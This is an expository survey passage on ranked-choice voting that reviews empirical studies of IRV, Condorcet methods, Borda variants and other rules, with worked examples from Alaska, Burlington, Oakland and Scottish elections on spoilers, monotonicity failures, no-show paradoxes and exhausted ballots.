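In 2024 and 2025, a team at the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy analysed about 4,000 ranked-ballot elections, including about 2,000 political ones. The institute believes this is the largest study of its kind. The study's data site, Wellesley College's *Studying RCV methods with real election data*, lists 567 elections from the United States, 327 from Australia and 1,128 from Scotland. According to The Fulcrum's *Why Mathematicians Love Ranked Choice Voting*, the team also simulated more than 60 million elections based on the Cooperative Election Study.

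Volić (2025), in *New study finds a more effective way to hold US elections*, describes a comparison of plurality, IRV, Bucklin, several versions of the Borda count, Condorcet methods and a few others. IRV and Condorcet methods did best, as they were the least prone to spoilers, mostly resisted strategic voting and rarely elected weak candidates. Volić reports that plurality produced a spoiler up to 15 times more often than ranked-choice voting and was 50 percent more likely to elect an extreme candidate. The figure of 15 is the largest ratio found, and it doesn't show how common spoilers are, since 15 times a very small rate can still be small.

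The team counted only elections in which removing a single loser changes the winner, so the study's definition of a spoiler is narrower than the no-spoiler axiom. The eleven-voter profile in the first section would not be counted under IRV, because the winner changes only if B and D both drop out. The counts can therefore miss violations of the axiom, especially in elections with many candidates.

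Most of the Scottish elections filled several seats, and candidates of the same party often split their supporters' first-place votes. This probably makes plurality look more prone to spoilers than it would be in real single-seat races. To address this, the team also prepared versions of the elections with one candidate per party, using eight different ways of choosing whom to keep.

In a separate test, the team measured vote-splitting directly by adding a "clone" of a leading candidate to each election. The clone had a chance of between 0 and 50 percent of appearing ahead of the original on a ballot. Suppose Peltola had faced a clone in Alaska who was next to her on every ballot and ahead of her on 30 percent of them. Under plurality, she would have kept only about 53,100 first places and lost to Palin, who had 58,974. Under IRV, the clone would have been eliminated first with about 22,700,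 all of those ballots would have gone to Peltola, and the count would have continued as it did in the real election.

To identify weak winners, the team called a winner "fringe" if their Borda score fell below a set percentage of the highest Borda score, and it tried nine cutoffs. A Borda winner can never be fringe by this definition, so the test is informative about IRV, plurality and Condorcet methods but favours Borda.

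### Why IRV and Condorcet methods nearly always agree

Flanigan and Volić report that IRV and Condorcet methods agreed in over 99 percent of about 3,000 elections, so they chose different winners in fewer than 30. Many of the 3,000 elections had a clear favourite. A candidate with more than half of the first-place votes wins under both methods, and so does a Condorcet winner who reaches the last round of IRV. The methods can disagree only if the Condorcet winner is eliminated before the last round or there is no Condorcet winner.

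Flanigan and Volić also report that IRV does slightly worse than Condorcet methods on spoilers. Part of this difference follows from the definitions. A Condorcet winner still beats everyone left after any losers drop out, so a Condorcet method can have a spoiler only when there is no Condorcet winner. In Todd and Volić's American, Scottish and Australian collections, 16 of 1,936 elections (0.8 percent) had no Condorcet winner. A Condorcet method would have avoided the spoilers in Alaska and Burlington, but not in Ward 2.

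The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy concludes that choosing between IRV and a Condorcet method would make little practical difference. Condorcet methods looked slightly better in its simulations, but it leans toward IRV because it believes IRV has logistical and pragmatic advantages. Its ballot comparison did not test those advantages, so someone who weighs them differently could accept the results and still prefer a Condorcet method.

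### Several rules on the same ballots

*Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections* (Calia, Conigliari and colleagues) compares the winners under plurality, IRV, Borda and Baldwin's method with the Condorcet winner. It uses 452 single-seat political elections and 69 elections in trade unions and similar organisations. Baldwin's method works like IRV but eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score in each round. The table gives each rule's Condorcet efficiency.

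| Rule | Political elections | Unions and similar | All 521 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 98.4% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Borda | 95.6% | 89.4% | 94.8% |
| Baldwin | 94.2% | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| Plurality | 92.7% | 81.8% | 91.3% |

IRV elected the Condorcet winner most often in both groups, and plurality did so least often. In the union elections, plurality failed to elect nearly one in five Condorcet winners. All the rules chose the same winner in 85.4 percent of the 521 elections.

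Baldwin's low figure is surprising because the method always elects the Condorcet winner when ballots are complete. Many of these ballots were incomplete, and Calia and colleagues gave full points to the candidates a voter ranked and none to the rest. A candidate who appeared on more ballots could therefore overtake one who beat them head to head. The way officials or researchers score incomplete ballots can thus make a Condorcet method fail to elect the Condorcet winner.

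Calia and colleagues' figure for IRV is lower than other studies suggest. An efficiency of 98.4 percent in the political elections means that IRV missed the Condorcet winner about seven times, whereas Graham-Squire and McCune found two misses in their 182 elections. Calia and colleagues used a broader collection, including elections from Ireland and ballots from Vermont precincts. However, Burlington is the only miss they describe, so it is unclear which elections account for the rest.

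The ranking of Borda and plurality also differs between datasets. Borda failed the Condorcet winner axiom more than twice as often as plurality in Xia's test on 315 PrefLib profiles, but less often than plurality here. Neither collection is a random sample of elections, so the comparison depends on which ballots the researchers had.

Calia and colleagues also looked for spoilers in 444 elections by removing one losing candidate at a time. They found 29 spoilers for plurality, 8 for Borda, 5 for IRV and none for Baldwin. Plurality's rate of 6.5 percent is about six times IRV's 1.1 percent, a smaller ratio than the maximum of 15 that Volić reports. Baldwin did best on this test but poorly at electing Condorcet winners, so doing well on one axiom did not guarantee doing well on the other.

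Plurality would have passed over the Condorcet winner in Major League Baseball's 2016 vote for the American League's best pitcher. Justin Verlander had 14 of the 30 first places and Rick Porcello had 8, but all 16 voters who did not put Verlander first ranked Porcello above him. Porcello therefore won the head-to-head comparison by 16 to 14. He received the award, and would also have won under IRV, Borda or Baldwin. The rules all agreed in 72 of the 77 award votes that Calia and colleagues examined, perhaps because publishing the voters' names encourages them to follow the consensus.

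### Changing the Borda count

The Borda count needs a convention for short ballots, and different conventions can elect different candidates. Fox and Bruyns tested five variants on 421 American elections from 2004 to 2023. Three use the usual equal steps between places but treat short ballots differently. If a voter ranks three of five candidates, the variants award these points:

| Variant | First | Second | Third | Each unranked candidate |
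|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Modified | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Averaged | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |

The untreated variant rewards bullet votes, since a voter who ranks only a favourite gives that candidate the full 5 points and every rival nothing. The modified variant removes this reward by making a bullet vote worth 1 point, but it gives less influence to voters who rank fewer candidates. Fox and Bruyns favour the averaged variant, in which every ballot distributes the same total number of points.

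The other two variants widen the point gaps between the top ranks. With five candidates, the exponential scale is 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the quadratic scale is 11, 7, 4, 2 and 1. Both aim to address a common complaint about Borda, that a candidate ranked first by more than half of voters can lose. If seven of eleven voters rank the candidates ABC and four rank them BCA, B wins by 26 points to 25 under the usual scale of 3, 2 and 1, although a majority ranks A first. With three candidates, both variants use the scale 4, 2 and 1, and A wins by 32 to 30.

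Fox and Bruyns found that such majority failures were rare under some variants and absent under others. This is a weaker test than the Condorcet winner axiom, because a candidate can be the Condorcet winner without a majority of first places, as Begich was. The variants can never violate monotonicity, but they gave voters more opportunities than IRV did to get a better result by leaving candidates off their ballots or by moving a compromise candidate to the top.

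On the Alaska ballots, all three variants with equal steps elect Begich. With the stretched scale of 4, 2 and 1, the result is much closer and depends on how bullet votes are scored. If the two unranked candidates on each bullet vote share the remaining 3 points, Begich beats Peltola by about 454,000 points to 451,300. If they get nothing, Peltola wins by about 402,600 to 386,500. Larger steps at the top favor candidates with many first places, which in Alaska helps Peltola against Begich, the Condorcet winner.

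Fox and Bruyns also cite McCune and McCune's earlier comparison of voting rules on American ballots, in which plurality and one Borda variant chose the same winner only about 76 percent of the time. Calia and colleagues found 89 percent agreement between plurality and their version of Borda. A figure for "the Borda count" therefore means little unless the report also gives the scoring convention and the set of elections used.

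### Disagreement in close elections

Calia and colleagues found that the rules disagree mainly in close elections, as measured by the gap between the two highest Borda scores. IRV and Baldwin's method chose different winners in 25 of 430 elections, and all but a few of those 25 had some of the smallest gaps in the collection. The collection also included many lopsided contests, which raise the average agreement without testing the rules much. One was Hawaii's 2020 Democratic presidential primary, which Joe Biden won easily after Bernie Sanders had withdrawn.

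The American Psychological Association's 2007 presidential election shows that a small difference in scores can determine whether a method elects the Condorcet winner. James Bray won under IRV, with 13,318 people voting. He was also the plurality winner and the Condorcet winner, preferred to his closest rival by 51 percent of the voters who ranked at least one of the two. Borda and Baldwin would have elected the rival, who appeared on 204 more ballots and had a Borda score of 39,518 to Bray's 39,424, a difference of 0.24 percent.

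Bullet votes, which rank only one candidate, also make the rules agree more often. About 42 percent of voters in the 430 elections cast one, and if everyone did, all the rules would elect the plurality winner. When Calia and colleagues simulated elections with random rankings, which keep the candidates close to a tie, the rules disagreed much more often than on real ballots.

An election can be close under IRV even when the gap in Borda scores is wide. In Burlington, Montroll's Borda score was 12 percent higher than the next candidate's, but the IRV result depended on who was eliminated when three candidates remained, and Montroll was only 428 first places behind Kiss. In Alaska, Begich trailed Palin by 5,164 first places at the same stage, less than 3 percent of the ballots. Montroll and Begich were the Condorcet winners, and each would have won the last round if he had survived that elimination.

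## How are monotonicity failures and no-show paradoxes found, and how common are they?

Monotonicity failures and no-show paradoxes are harder to detect than Condorcet failures, because a researcher has to find a change to the ballots that produces them. Under IRV, this change usually alters the order in which candidates are eliminated.

### Burlington with 750 ballots changed

Bob Kiss won the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, although Andy Montroll was the Condorcet winner. Graham-Squire and McCune give the ballots for the last three candidates.

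| First choice | Kiss second | Montroll second | Wright second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiss | – | 2,043 | 371 | 568 | 2,982 |
| Montroll | 1,332 | – | 767 | 455 | 2,554 |
| Wright | 495 | 1,513 | – | 1,289 | 3,297 |

In the real count, Montroll drops out and Kiss beats Wright. Kiss would lose if 750 of Wright's supporters moved him to the top of their ballots (450 who ranked only Wright and 300 who ranked Kiss second). Kiss would then have 3,732 first places, still short of a majority, and Wright would drop out with 2,547, seven fewer than Montroll. Of the remaining Wright ballots, 1,513 would go to Montroll and 195 to Kiss, so Montroll would win by 4,067 to 3,927.

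The failure occurs only if between 744 and 1,084 Wright supporters switch to Kiss. Wright leads Montroll by 743 first places, so with fewer switches Montroll still drops out. The 495 Wright supporters who ranked Kiss second already prefer Kiss to Montroll, so their switches don't affect a contest between those two. But each switch by someone who ranked only Wright gives Kiss a new vote in that contest, which Montroll leads by only 590. With more than 1,084 switches, at least 590 come from outside the group of 495, so Kiss ties or beats Montroll and the failure disappears.

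### How close the candidates must be

Miller (2012), in *Closeness Matters*, gives exact conditions for three-candidate elections in which all voters rank everyone. Suppose that X wins, Y loses the last round and Z drops out first, and that they have *x*, *y* and *z* first places among *n* voters. In an upward failure, the winner loses by moving up some ballots. X must take enough first places from Y to put Y behind Z, but not so many that X gains a majority:

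$$\frac n2-x>y-z$$

Since *x* = *n* − *y* − *z*, this simplifies to *z* > *n*/4. An upward failure is possible exactly when Z has more than a quarter of the first-place votes and would beat X head to head. In Burlington, Montroll had 29 percent of the first-place votes and would have beaten Kiss head to head.

X beats Y in the last round, so if Z beats X, either Z is the Condorcet winner or the three candidates form a cycle. With three candidates and complete ballots, an upward failure is therefore impossible when IRV elects the Condorcet winner.

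In a downward failure, a losing candidate would win if some voters ranked it lower. Suppose some of Y's supporters put Z first instead, so that X is eliminated and Y beats Z. This requires X to have less than a third of the first-place votes, more than *x* − *z* of Y's supporters to rank Z second, and Y to keep enough votes to beat Z.

Sometimes only a narrow range of vote changes can meet these conditions. In a 2020 election for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, Engardio had 14,119 first places when three candidates remained, Melgar had 11,652 and Nguyen had 10,855. Nguyen was eliminated and Melgar won. If 800 of Engardio's supporters had ranked Nguyen first, Melgar would have been eliminated instead, and Engardio would have beaten Nguyen by 17,369 to 17,363. On the published ballots, the failure requires between 798 and 802 such switches.

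For a no-show paradox, enough Y supporters who prefer Z to X must stay at home that Y is eliminated instead of Z. Each absence also reduces Z's head-to-head lead over X by one vote, so that lead must be larger than Y's lead over Z in first places. In Burlington, Z led X by 590 votes and Y led Z by 743, so there was no paradox. In Alaska's August 2022 election, the same leads were 8,442 and 5,164, and there was a paradox.

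### Searching for failures

McCune and Wilson (2025) report in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* that Graham-Squire has since found exact conditions for no-show paradoxes in three-candidate elections with short ballots. When there are more candidates, researchers have to search for the paradoxes.

McCune and Graham-Squire (2023), in *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*, describe two kinds of program. To find an upward failure, the more sophisticated one picks a winner and one other candidate. It checks whether moving the winner to first place on enough ballots from the other candidate's supporters could get the other candidate eliminated before the one who was actually eliminated. If so, it changes those ballots and recounts the election. After trying every such pair, it removes the first candidate eliminated and repeats the process for the next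 round. The other program uses brute force, moving the winner up on one ballot after another and recounting.

The brute-force search found no additional monotonicity failures, but it found several no-show paradoxes that the more sophisticated program had missed. That program also produced a few false alarms, so McCune and Graham-Squire checked every reported failure by hand.

Since these programs can miss failures, the observed rates are lower bounds. An earlier version of the Scottish study found 21 upward failures, and the later version found 23 in the same number of elections. McCune and Graham-Squire believe they have now found all or almost all of the failures.

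### Rates in American and Scottish elections

Among the 182 American elections without a first-round majority, Graham-Squire and McCune found upward monotonicity failures in Burlington, Alaska and Minneapolis Ward 2. They found downward failures in San Francisco and Minneapolis Ward 2, and a no-show paradox only in Alaska.

The 2022 school board election in Oakland had both an upward and a downward monotonicity failure. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (McCune 2023) shows that Pecolia Manigo was eliminated only 37 first-place votes behind Mike Hutchinson, who then beat Nick Resnick. If 40 of Resnick's supporters had put Manigo first, Hutchinson would have been eliminated and Resnick would have won. McCune says this would work with up to 598 such switches. But each switch takes a vote from Resnick and gives one to Manigo in the last round, so the limit based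 on McCune's own ballot counts is 299.

The table also gives later American rates, which match the original counts with Oakland added, and the Scottish results.

| Failure | 182 American elections | Later American rate | 1,079 Scottish elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 1.6% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Downward | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| No-show | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3.6% |

All but 30 of the Scottish elections filled several seats, using the single transferable vote (STV), the multi-seat version of IRV. A candidate who reaches a quota of votes wins a seat, and votes above the quota pass to other candidates at a reduced value. The timing of these transfers can cause failures impossible in a single-seat election.

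In Shetland's Ward 7 in 2017, for example, Campbell reached the quota of 299 votes exactly. One of those ballots ranked Valente second and Westlake fifth. Westlake won the last of the four seats, with Valente less than three votes behind. If that voter had not voted, Campbell would have been one vote short and reached the quota a round later. The transfers would have changed, and Valente would have finished ahead of Westlake by 270.34 votes to 270.22.

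The Scottish figures also depend on how the failures and paradoxes are defined. Eight of the 17 downward failures involve voters who ranked only one candidate and then put somebody else first, a change that the traditional definition does not cover. McCune and Graham-Squire counted a no-show paradox only if the voters who stay at home prefer the candidate who gains a seat to the one who loses it, and no other winner changes. They admit that a voter might still prefer the original group of winners as a whole.

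Graham-Squire and McCune also looked for compromise voting failures, in which some voters could have elected a candidate they preferred to the winner by ranking that candidate first. They list seven in the American database, or 3.8 percent. One is the 2008 election for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, which McCarthy won. When three candidates remained, Bunney had 118,690 votes, McCarthy had 92,208 and Goings had 77,417. If 15,000 Bunney supporters who preferred Goings to McCarthy had ranked Goings first, McCarthy would have been eliminated and Goings would have won. But if more than 26,482 had done so, Bunney would have been eliminated instead, and McCarthy would have beaten Goings.

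### Why models give higher rates

In large three-candidate elections under IAC, 4.5 percent of profiles allow an upward failure and 2.0 percent a downward one. Under IC, the figures are 12.2 and 5.0 percent. Plassmann and Tideman's model, fitted to real rankings, puts monotonicity failures at only about 1 percent.

Joseph Ornstein and Robert Norman found much higher rates in a spatial model in which three candidates change their positions in response to polls. According to the summary in Nagel's *Comments on Ornstein and Norman* (2013), upward failures were possible in 0.7 to 51 percent of elections, depending on how voters' opinions were distributed and how long the candidates had been adjusting. In competitive elections, the rate was at least 15 percent.

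Miller tested how far closeness explains such differences. He calls an election competitive if the weakest of the three candidates has more than a quarter of the first choices. He generated three samples of 256,000 random profiles, varying how much the candidates' support differed from one election to the next. He also used results from 2,642 parliamentary contests in England from 1992 to 2010. These were plurality elections, so he treated the votes as first choices and estimated second choices from national surveys. The table counts elections in which an upward or downward failure was possible.

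| Elections | Share that were competitive | Failure rate in competitive elections | Failure rate in all elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, support varies little | 98.2% | 36.9% | 36.3% |
| Random, support varies more | 69.0% | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Random, support varies most | 48.3% | 25.4% | 12.5% |
| English contests | 4.2% | 40.2% | 1.7% |

The English contests have by far the lowest overall rate, 1.7 percent, because only 112 of the 2,642 contests (4.2 percent) were competitive. Of the competitive contests, 40.2 percent were vulnerable, a higher share than in any random sample. The entire gap between the English and random samples is therefore due to differences in how close the contests were.

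The failure rate also depends on voters' second choices. In competitive contests, it fell to 13.4 percent when Miller gave the English voters random second choices and rose to 50.9 percent when he assumed that nobody ranked the centrist Liberal Democrats last. Under that second assumption, an upward failure is possible whenever a centrist with more than a quarter of the first-place votes finishes third. The 40.2 percent figure is therefore sensitive to the survey estimates, which assume that a party's supporters have the same mix of second choices in every constituency.

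Real IRV elections also show a higher failure rate when races are close. McCune and Graham-Squire cite an earlier study of 135 elections in Burlington and parts of California that found only the Burlington upward failure. That is 0.7 percent of the elections, 2.7 percent of the 37 that went to a second round, and 7.7 percent of the 13 that were competitive three-candidate races. The last figure is very uncertain. If the 13 were a random sample, one failure would be compatible with a true rate from 0.2 to 36 percent.

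Miller adds that IRV may produce more close three-way races, because supporters of a third candidate have less reason to worry about wasting their votes. If so, failure rates estimated from past plurality elections would be too low.

### No-show paradoxes under Condorcet methods

Many Condorcet methods, including Copeland's, never violate monotonicity, but Moulin proved that every Condorcet method is open to the no-show paradox when there are four or more candidates. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) uses a computer search to show that, with four candidates, a Condorcet method can avoid the paradox for up to 11 voters but not for 12 or more. With three candidates, the paradox is avoidable for any number of voters. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) prove in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* that, among Condorcet methods whose result depends only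 on each ranking's share of the vote, only MaxiMin or a version of it that breaks some of its ties can do this.

Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel (2019), in *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions*, estimated how often a single voter could get a better result by not voting. They tested six methods, including Tideman's, which elects the candidate whose head-to-head losses have the smallest total margin. The table gives the highest rate they found for any number of voters under two of their five models.

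| Rule | 4 candidates, IAC | 4 candidates, spatial | 30 candidates, IAC | 30 candidates, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.7% | 1.6% | 5.1% | 7.7% |
| Baldwin | 3.1% | 0.4% | 35.4% | 2.5% |
| Nanson | 2.8% | 0.4% | 34.8% | 2.4% |
| MaxiMin | 0.6% | 0.1% | 28.0% | 2.3% |
| Tideman | 0.7% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 2.4% |
| Copeland | 5.5% | 0.9% | 31.0% | 4.3% |

With four candidates, the paradox is uncommon under every method. With 30, it becomes frequent in the IAC model for every method except Black's, but stays below 8 percent in the spatial model. *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021) tests a related axiom, that adding a ballot with the winner in first place should not make that candidate lose. It also finds that violations become much more frequent as candidates are added.

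With 30 candidates, Black's method has the lowest rate of no-show paradoxes under IAC but the highest in the spatial model. IAC seldom produces a Condorcet winner with that many candidates, so Black's method nearly always uses the Borda count, which is immune to the paradox. The spatial model more often produces a Condorcet winner, or a candidate who just misses being one, so one voter's absence can switch the method between electing the Condorcet winner and using the Borda count.

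All the rates in the table come from elections with at most 51 voters. Under IAC, the rates fall at least as fast as 1/*n* as the electorate grows. Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel also checked 315 PrefLib profiles and found the paradox in four of them, but it never occurred under MaxiMin or Tideman's method. These figures are not comparable with the IRV rates, which include cases where thousands of voters stay at home together.

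### Does it matter if voters cannot exploit a failure?

Graham-Squire and McCune argue that monotonicity failures and no-show paradoxes are of little practical concern, partly because it would be absurd for voters to try to cause one. Even the simpler compromise vote in Pierce County required Bunney's supporters to foresee that Bunney would lose to McCarthy and that Goings was close enough to overtake McCarthy, and then to switch in the right numbers. FairVote, an American group that campaigns for IRV, also calls the problem "of little consequence" in *Monotonicity and IRV*. It gives more weight to other criteria that IRV meets, such as later-no-harm, which says that ranking more candidates should never hurt a voter's favourite.

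Nagel argues that exploiting an upward failure would be benign because it would elect the Condorcet winner. In San Francisco, however, exploiting the downward failure would have let the 800 Engardio supporters replace Melgar, the Condorcet winner, with Engardio.

Miller replies that failures don't require strategy, as do Fox and Bruyns. A candidate can lose because of successful campaigning or win because of lost support. Fox and Bruyns imagine that 6,000 Alaska voters had planned to rank Mary Peltola first and Sarah Palin second, but decided in the last week of the campaign to vote only for Palin. Nick Begich would have won if they had not changed their minds, so Peltola would owe her victory to losing their support. We cannot tell from the ballots whether this happened. There is no evidence that it did, and it would have required thousands of voters to change in one direction without similar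 numbers changing in other directions.

A recount could reveal a monotonicity failure. Miller imagines officials announcing that they had mistakenly counted some of the winner's first-place votes for another candidate, and that correcting the error makes the winner lose.

Because these failures are hard to exploit, they give little reason to worry about strategic voting, but critics can still object that they are unfair. In a 2017 by-election in Perth, Scotland, 620 voters ranked Leitch first, Barrett second and Coates third, and Coates won. If 151 of them had stayed at home, Barrett would have won. By turning out, those 151 voters got their third choice instead of their second, whether or not they could have foreseen it.

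Upward failures and no-show paradoxes add less to the case against IRV than their separate rates suggest. In three-candidate races they occur only when IRV fails to elect the Condorcet winner or there is a cycle, so the same elections, such as Alaska and Burlington, are counted under several axioms. Nagel also objects to judging IRV without comparing it with the alternatives. A top-two runoff can also violate monotonicity, and McCune and Graham-Squire cite an estimate that 20 percent of past French presidential elections, which use such a runoff, probably had a monotonicity failure.

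## What do cast ballots leave out?

The failure rates for real elections come mostly from files of ranked ballots. These files show how people ranked the candidates under the rule then in force, after officials had decided how to read unclear ballots. Inferring what voters wanted, or how another rule would have worked, requires assumptions that the ballots cannot confirm.

### Unclear ballots

Some voters skip a ranking or overvote by giving two candidates the same ranking. McCune describes how election offices handle these ballots. Alameda County in California, which includes Oakland, moves later choices up to fill any gap, while Alaska disregards everything after two blank rankings in a row. After an overvote, Alameda County ignores the rest of the ballot, but Minneapolis skips the overvote and goes on to the next choice.

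These differences matter only in very close races. In a 2021 city council election in Portland, Maine, the software count left Brandon Mazer and Roberto Rodriguez tied at 8,529 votes each, and Rodriguez won after a hand recount. Under the Minneapolis rules, the software would have put Mazer ahead by 8,552 to 8,539.

In Oakland's 2022 school board election, a wrong software setting put a losing candidate in office. The first round of the count left out more than 200 ballots with a write-in candidate or a blank in first place. As a result, Mike Hutchinson was 41 votes behind Pecolia Manigo and was eliminated, and Nick Resnick won. The corrected count made Hutchinson the winner, and Resnick resigned.

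The mistake also changed which axioms the election violated. With the faulty count, McCune found a no-show paradox instead of the downward monotonicity failure. An upward monotonicity failure was possible with either count.

### Unranked candidates

Voters leave rankings blank far more often than they mark them unclearly. In American elections, 35 percent of ballots are bullet votes, which rank only one candidate. Scottish voters can rank every candidate, but Graham-Squire, Jones and McCune (2024) report in *New Fairness Criteria for Truncated Ballots in Multi-Winner Ranked-Choice Elections* that only 13 percent of Scottish ballots give a complete ranking. Fourteen percent rank one candidate, and 58 percent rank fewer candidates than there are seats.

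Graham-Squire and McCune treat unranked candidates as tied for last, which matches the preferences of voters who like one candidate and don't care which of the others wins.

Researchers can also ignore blanks, on the grounds that voters may leave out candidates they know nothing about. Or they can fill in the blanks, as McCune and Wilson did, by assuming that voters who stopped early have the same preferences as others who share their favourite.

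The corrected Oakland ballots show how much the choice can matter. The table leaves out write-in candidates.

| First choice | Hutchinson second | Manigo second | Resnick second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson | – | 3,563 | 2,337 | 2,327 | 8,227 |
| Manigo | 4,194 | – | 2,150 | 1,846 | 8,190 |
| Resnick | 3,095 | 3,180 | – | 3,740 | 10,015 |

The next table gives the winner of each head-to-head contest, and the margin, under four treatments of these ballots.

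| Treatment | Manigo v. Hutchinson | Manigo v. Resnick | Hutchinson v. Resnick | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unranked candidates tied for last | Manigo by 48 | Resnick by 599 | Hutchinson by 256 | None |
| Blanks filled in | Manigo by 99 | Resnick by 115 | Hutchinson by 851 | None |
| Bullet votes dropped | Manigo by 529 | Manigo by 1,295 | Hutchinson by 1,669 | Manigo |
| Only ballots that rank both candidates | Manigo by 320 | Resnick by 991 | Resnick by 408 | Resnick |

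Hutchinson could also be the Condorcet winner. If the 3,740 voters who ranked only Resnick preferred Hutchinson to Manigo by 1,895 to 1,845, Hutchinson would beat both rivals.

Some treatments are more plausible than others. Someone who ranks Hutchinson and Manigo but not Resnick probably likes Resnick least, and the last treatment discards that information. Dropping bullet votes removes 30 percent of the voters, including 37 percent of Resnick's supporters but only 23 percent of Manigo's. The two treatments that keep every ballot both produce a cycle, so a cycle is the most reasonable reading, although a few dozen voters could have undone it.

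The Borda count raises the same problem. With three candidates, a first place earns 2 points and a second place 1. If a voter ranks only one candidate, the optimistic convention gives the other two 1 point each, as if both were second. The pessimistic convention gives them nothing, and the average convention gives them half a point each. The Oakland scores are:

| Convention | Hutchinson | Manigo | Resnick |
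|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 29,329 | 29,190 | 28,690 |
| Average | 26,536 | 26,156.5 | 26,603.5 |
| Pessimistic | 23,743 | 23,123 | 24,517 |

Hutchinson wins under the optimistic convention and Resnick under the other two. A bullet vote puts the voter's favourite 1 point ahead of each rival under the optimistic convention, 1.5 under the average and 2 under the pessimistic. Resnick received the most bullet votes, so he gains most as their weight increases.

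Including the write-in candidates, who had only 269 first places between them, makes Hutchinson the winner under the pessimistic convention as well, by 61,969 points to Resnick's 61,480. Oakland voters could rank five candidates, so with write-ins included a first place is worth 4 points and a second place 3. A second place then counts for three quarters as much as a first place instead of half, which helps Hutchinson.

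### Exhausted ballots

In an IRV count, a ballot is exhausted once all the candidates it ranks have been eliminated. The winner needs a majority of only the remaining ballots, and so can win with less than half of all ballots cast. Graham-Squire and McCune found this in 95 of their 182 American elections, far more often than any other failure they looked for. The 182 exclude at least 100 elections with a first-round majority, and including those would lower the rate to about a third at most.

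Some places limit how many candidates a voter may rank. In 72 of the 182 elections, the limit kept voters from ranking every candidate. There was a shortfall in 57 of these elections (79 percent) and in 38 of the other 110 (35 percent). In elections with a shortfall, the winner's average share of all ballots was 43.9 percent when the limit prevented a full ranking and 47.7 percent when it did not. The lowest share was 24.3 percent, in a 2010 race for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors.

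The limits probably don't fully explain this difference. A limit of three prevents a full ranking only if there are at least five candidates, and larger fields lead to more exhausted ballots anyway. Removing the limits would not end shortfalls. Alaska's 2022 elections had at most four candidates, and six of the 13 in the database still had a shortfall.

Stein (2023), in *Partially Informed Elections*, simulated the effect of such limits on four other rules by shortening all the ballots in Mallows profiles with four to seven candidates. A top-two runoff kept its original winner most often, followed by Schulze's Condorcet method, Bucklin and Coombs. But a rule may keep its winner simply because it uses little of the ranking. Plurality, for example, would never change its winner, since it uses only first places.

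A shortfall does not mean that the wrong candidate won. Suppose the winner leads by *L* votes in the last round and *E* ballots are exhausted. If all the exhausted voters had chosen between the two finalists, the runner-up would have needed more than this share of them to win:

$$\frac12+\frac{L}{2E}$$

In Alaska's August 2022 election, Mary Peltola won with 48.4 percent of all ballots. She led Sarah Palin by 5,221 votes, and 11,262 ballots that ranked only Nick Begich were exhausted. Palin would have needed 73 percent of those voters to win, but only 64 percent of the Begich supporters who gave a second choice preferred her. If the voters who ranked only Begich had split the same way, Peltola would still have won by about 2,150 votes.

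*Simpler Than You Think* (2026) applies this kind of test to 110 elections: 54 in New York City in 2021, 52 in Alaska in 2024 and four multi-seat races in Portland, Oregon, in 2024. For each losing candidate, an algorithm finds the fewest extra ballots that would have produced a win. If the election had at least that many exhausted ballots, several statistical models estimate how likely those ballots were to favour the loser. Some models treat all exhausted ballots alike, while others fill in each one to match complete ballots with the same first choice.

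Half of the New York elections had enough exhausted ballots for the runner-up to win if all of those ballots had counted for the runner-up. But under the models, a change of winner was very unlikely in 107 of the 110 elections. The exceptions were the New York mayoral primary, the primary for Queens borough president, and a race for the Alaska House of Representatives with a margin of 0.1 percent.

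Eric Adams won New York's mayoral primary by 7,197 votes, while about 140,000 ballots were exhausted, meaning they ranked neither Adams nor his final opponent, Kathryn Garcia. Garcia would have needed 52.6 percent of those ballots to win. Adams is still the likely winner in models that treat all exhausted ballots alike, but models that take first choices into account favour Garcia. The city's limit of five ranked candidates was not responsible, because enough voters had ranked fewer than five.

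The two studies are compatible. Shortfalls are common, but filling in ballots changes the winner only if the last round is close and the exhausted voters lean toward the runner-up. The 110 elections also include races with only two candidates, where exhausted ballots hardly matter, so the figure of 107 overstates how robust IRV would be in crowded races. The figure also covers only the IRV winner. Filling in ballots could change the Condorcet winner or create a monotonicity failure even when the IRV winner stays the same.

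### Ballots that rank only losers

Ballots can affect the result even if they express no preference between the candidates who end up competing for a seat. Graham-Squire and colleagues therefore propose two criteria for multi-seat elections. Under the first, removing ballots that rank only losing candidates should not change who wins. Under the second, removing ballots that rank only some of the winners should not cause any other winner to lose their seat.

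A 2012 election for three seats in East Ayrshire, Scotland, violates the criterion for losers. Holden, a Conservative, had only 135 first places and was eliminated early. Scott of Labour was then eliminated 3.5 votes behind Ross of the Scottish National Party, who won a seat. If 20 people who ranked only Holden had not voted, the quota for a seat would have fallen from 833 to 828. A Labour candidate who had already passed the quota would have had five more surplus votes to transfer, mostly to Scott. Scott would have finished just ahead of Ross and taken the seat.

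Graham-Squire and colleagues tested five rules on 1,070 multi-seat Scottish elections. Two are versions of STV. The others include the expanding approvals rule, which resembles Bucklin but has a quota for each seat, and the Chamberlin–Courant rule. Chamberlin–Courant scores each possible committee by adding up the Borda points that each voter gives their favourite member of it, and elects the committee with the highest total. The table shows how many elections violated each criterion.

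| Rule | Ballots ranking only losers | Ballots ranking only winners |
|---|---|---|
| STV as used in Scotland | 40 (3.7%) | 109 (10.2%) |
| Meek's version of STV | 19 (1.8%) | 104 (9.7%) |
| Expanding approvals | 54 (5.0%) | 199 (18.6%) |
| Chamberlin–Courant, optimistic | 0 | 23 (2.1%) |
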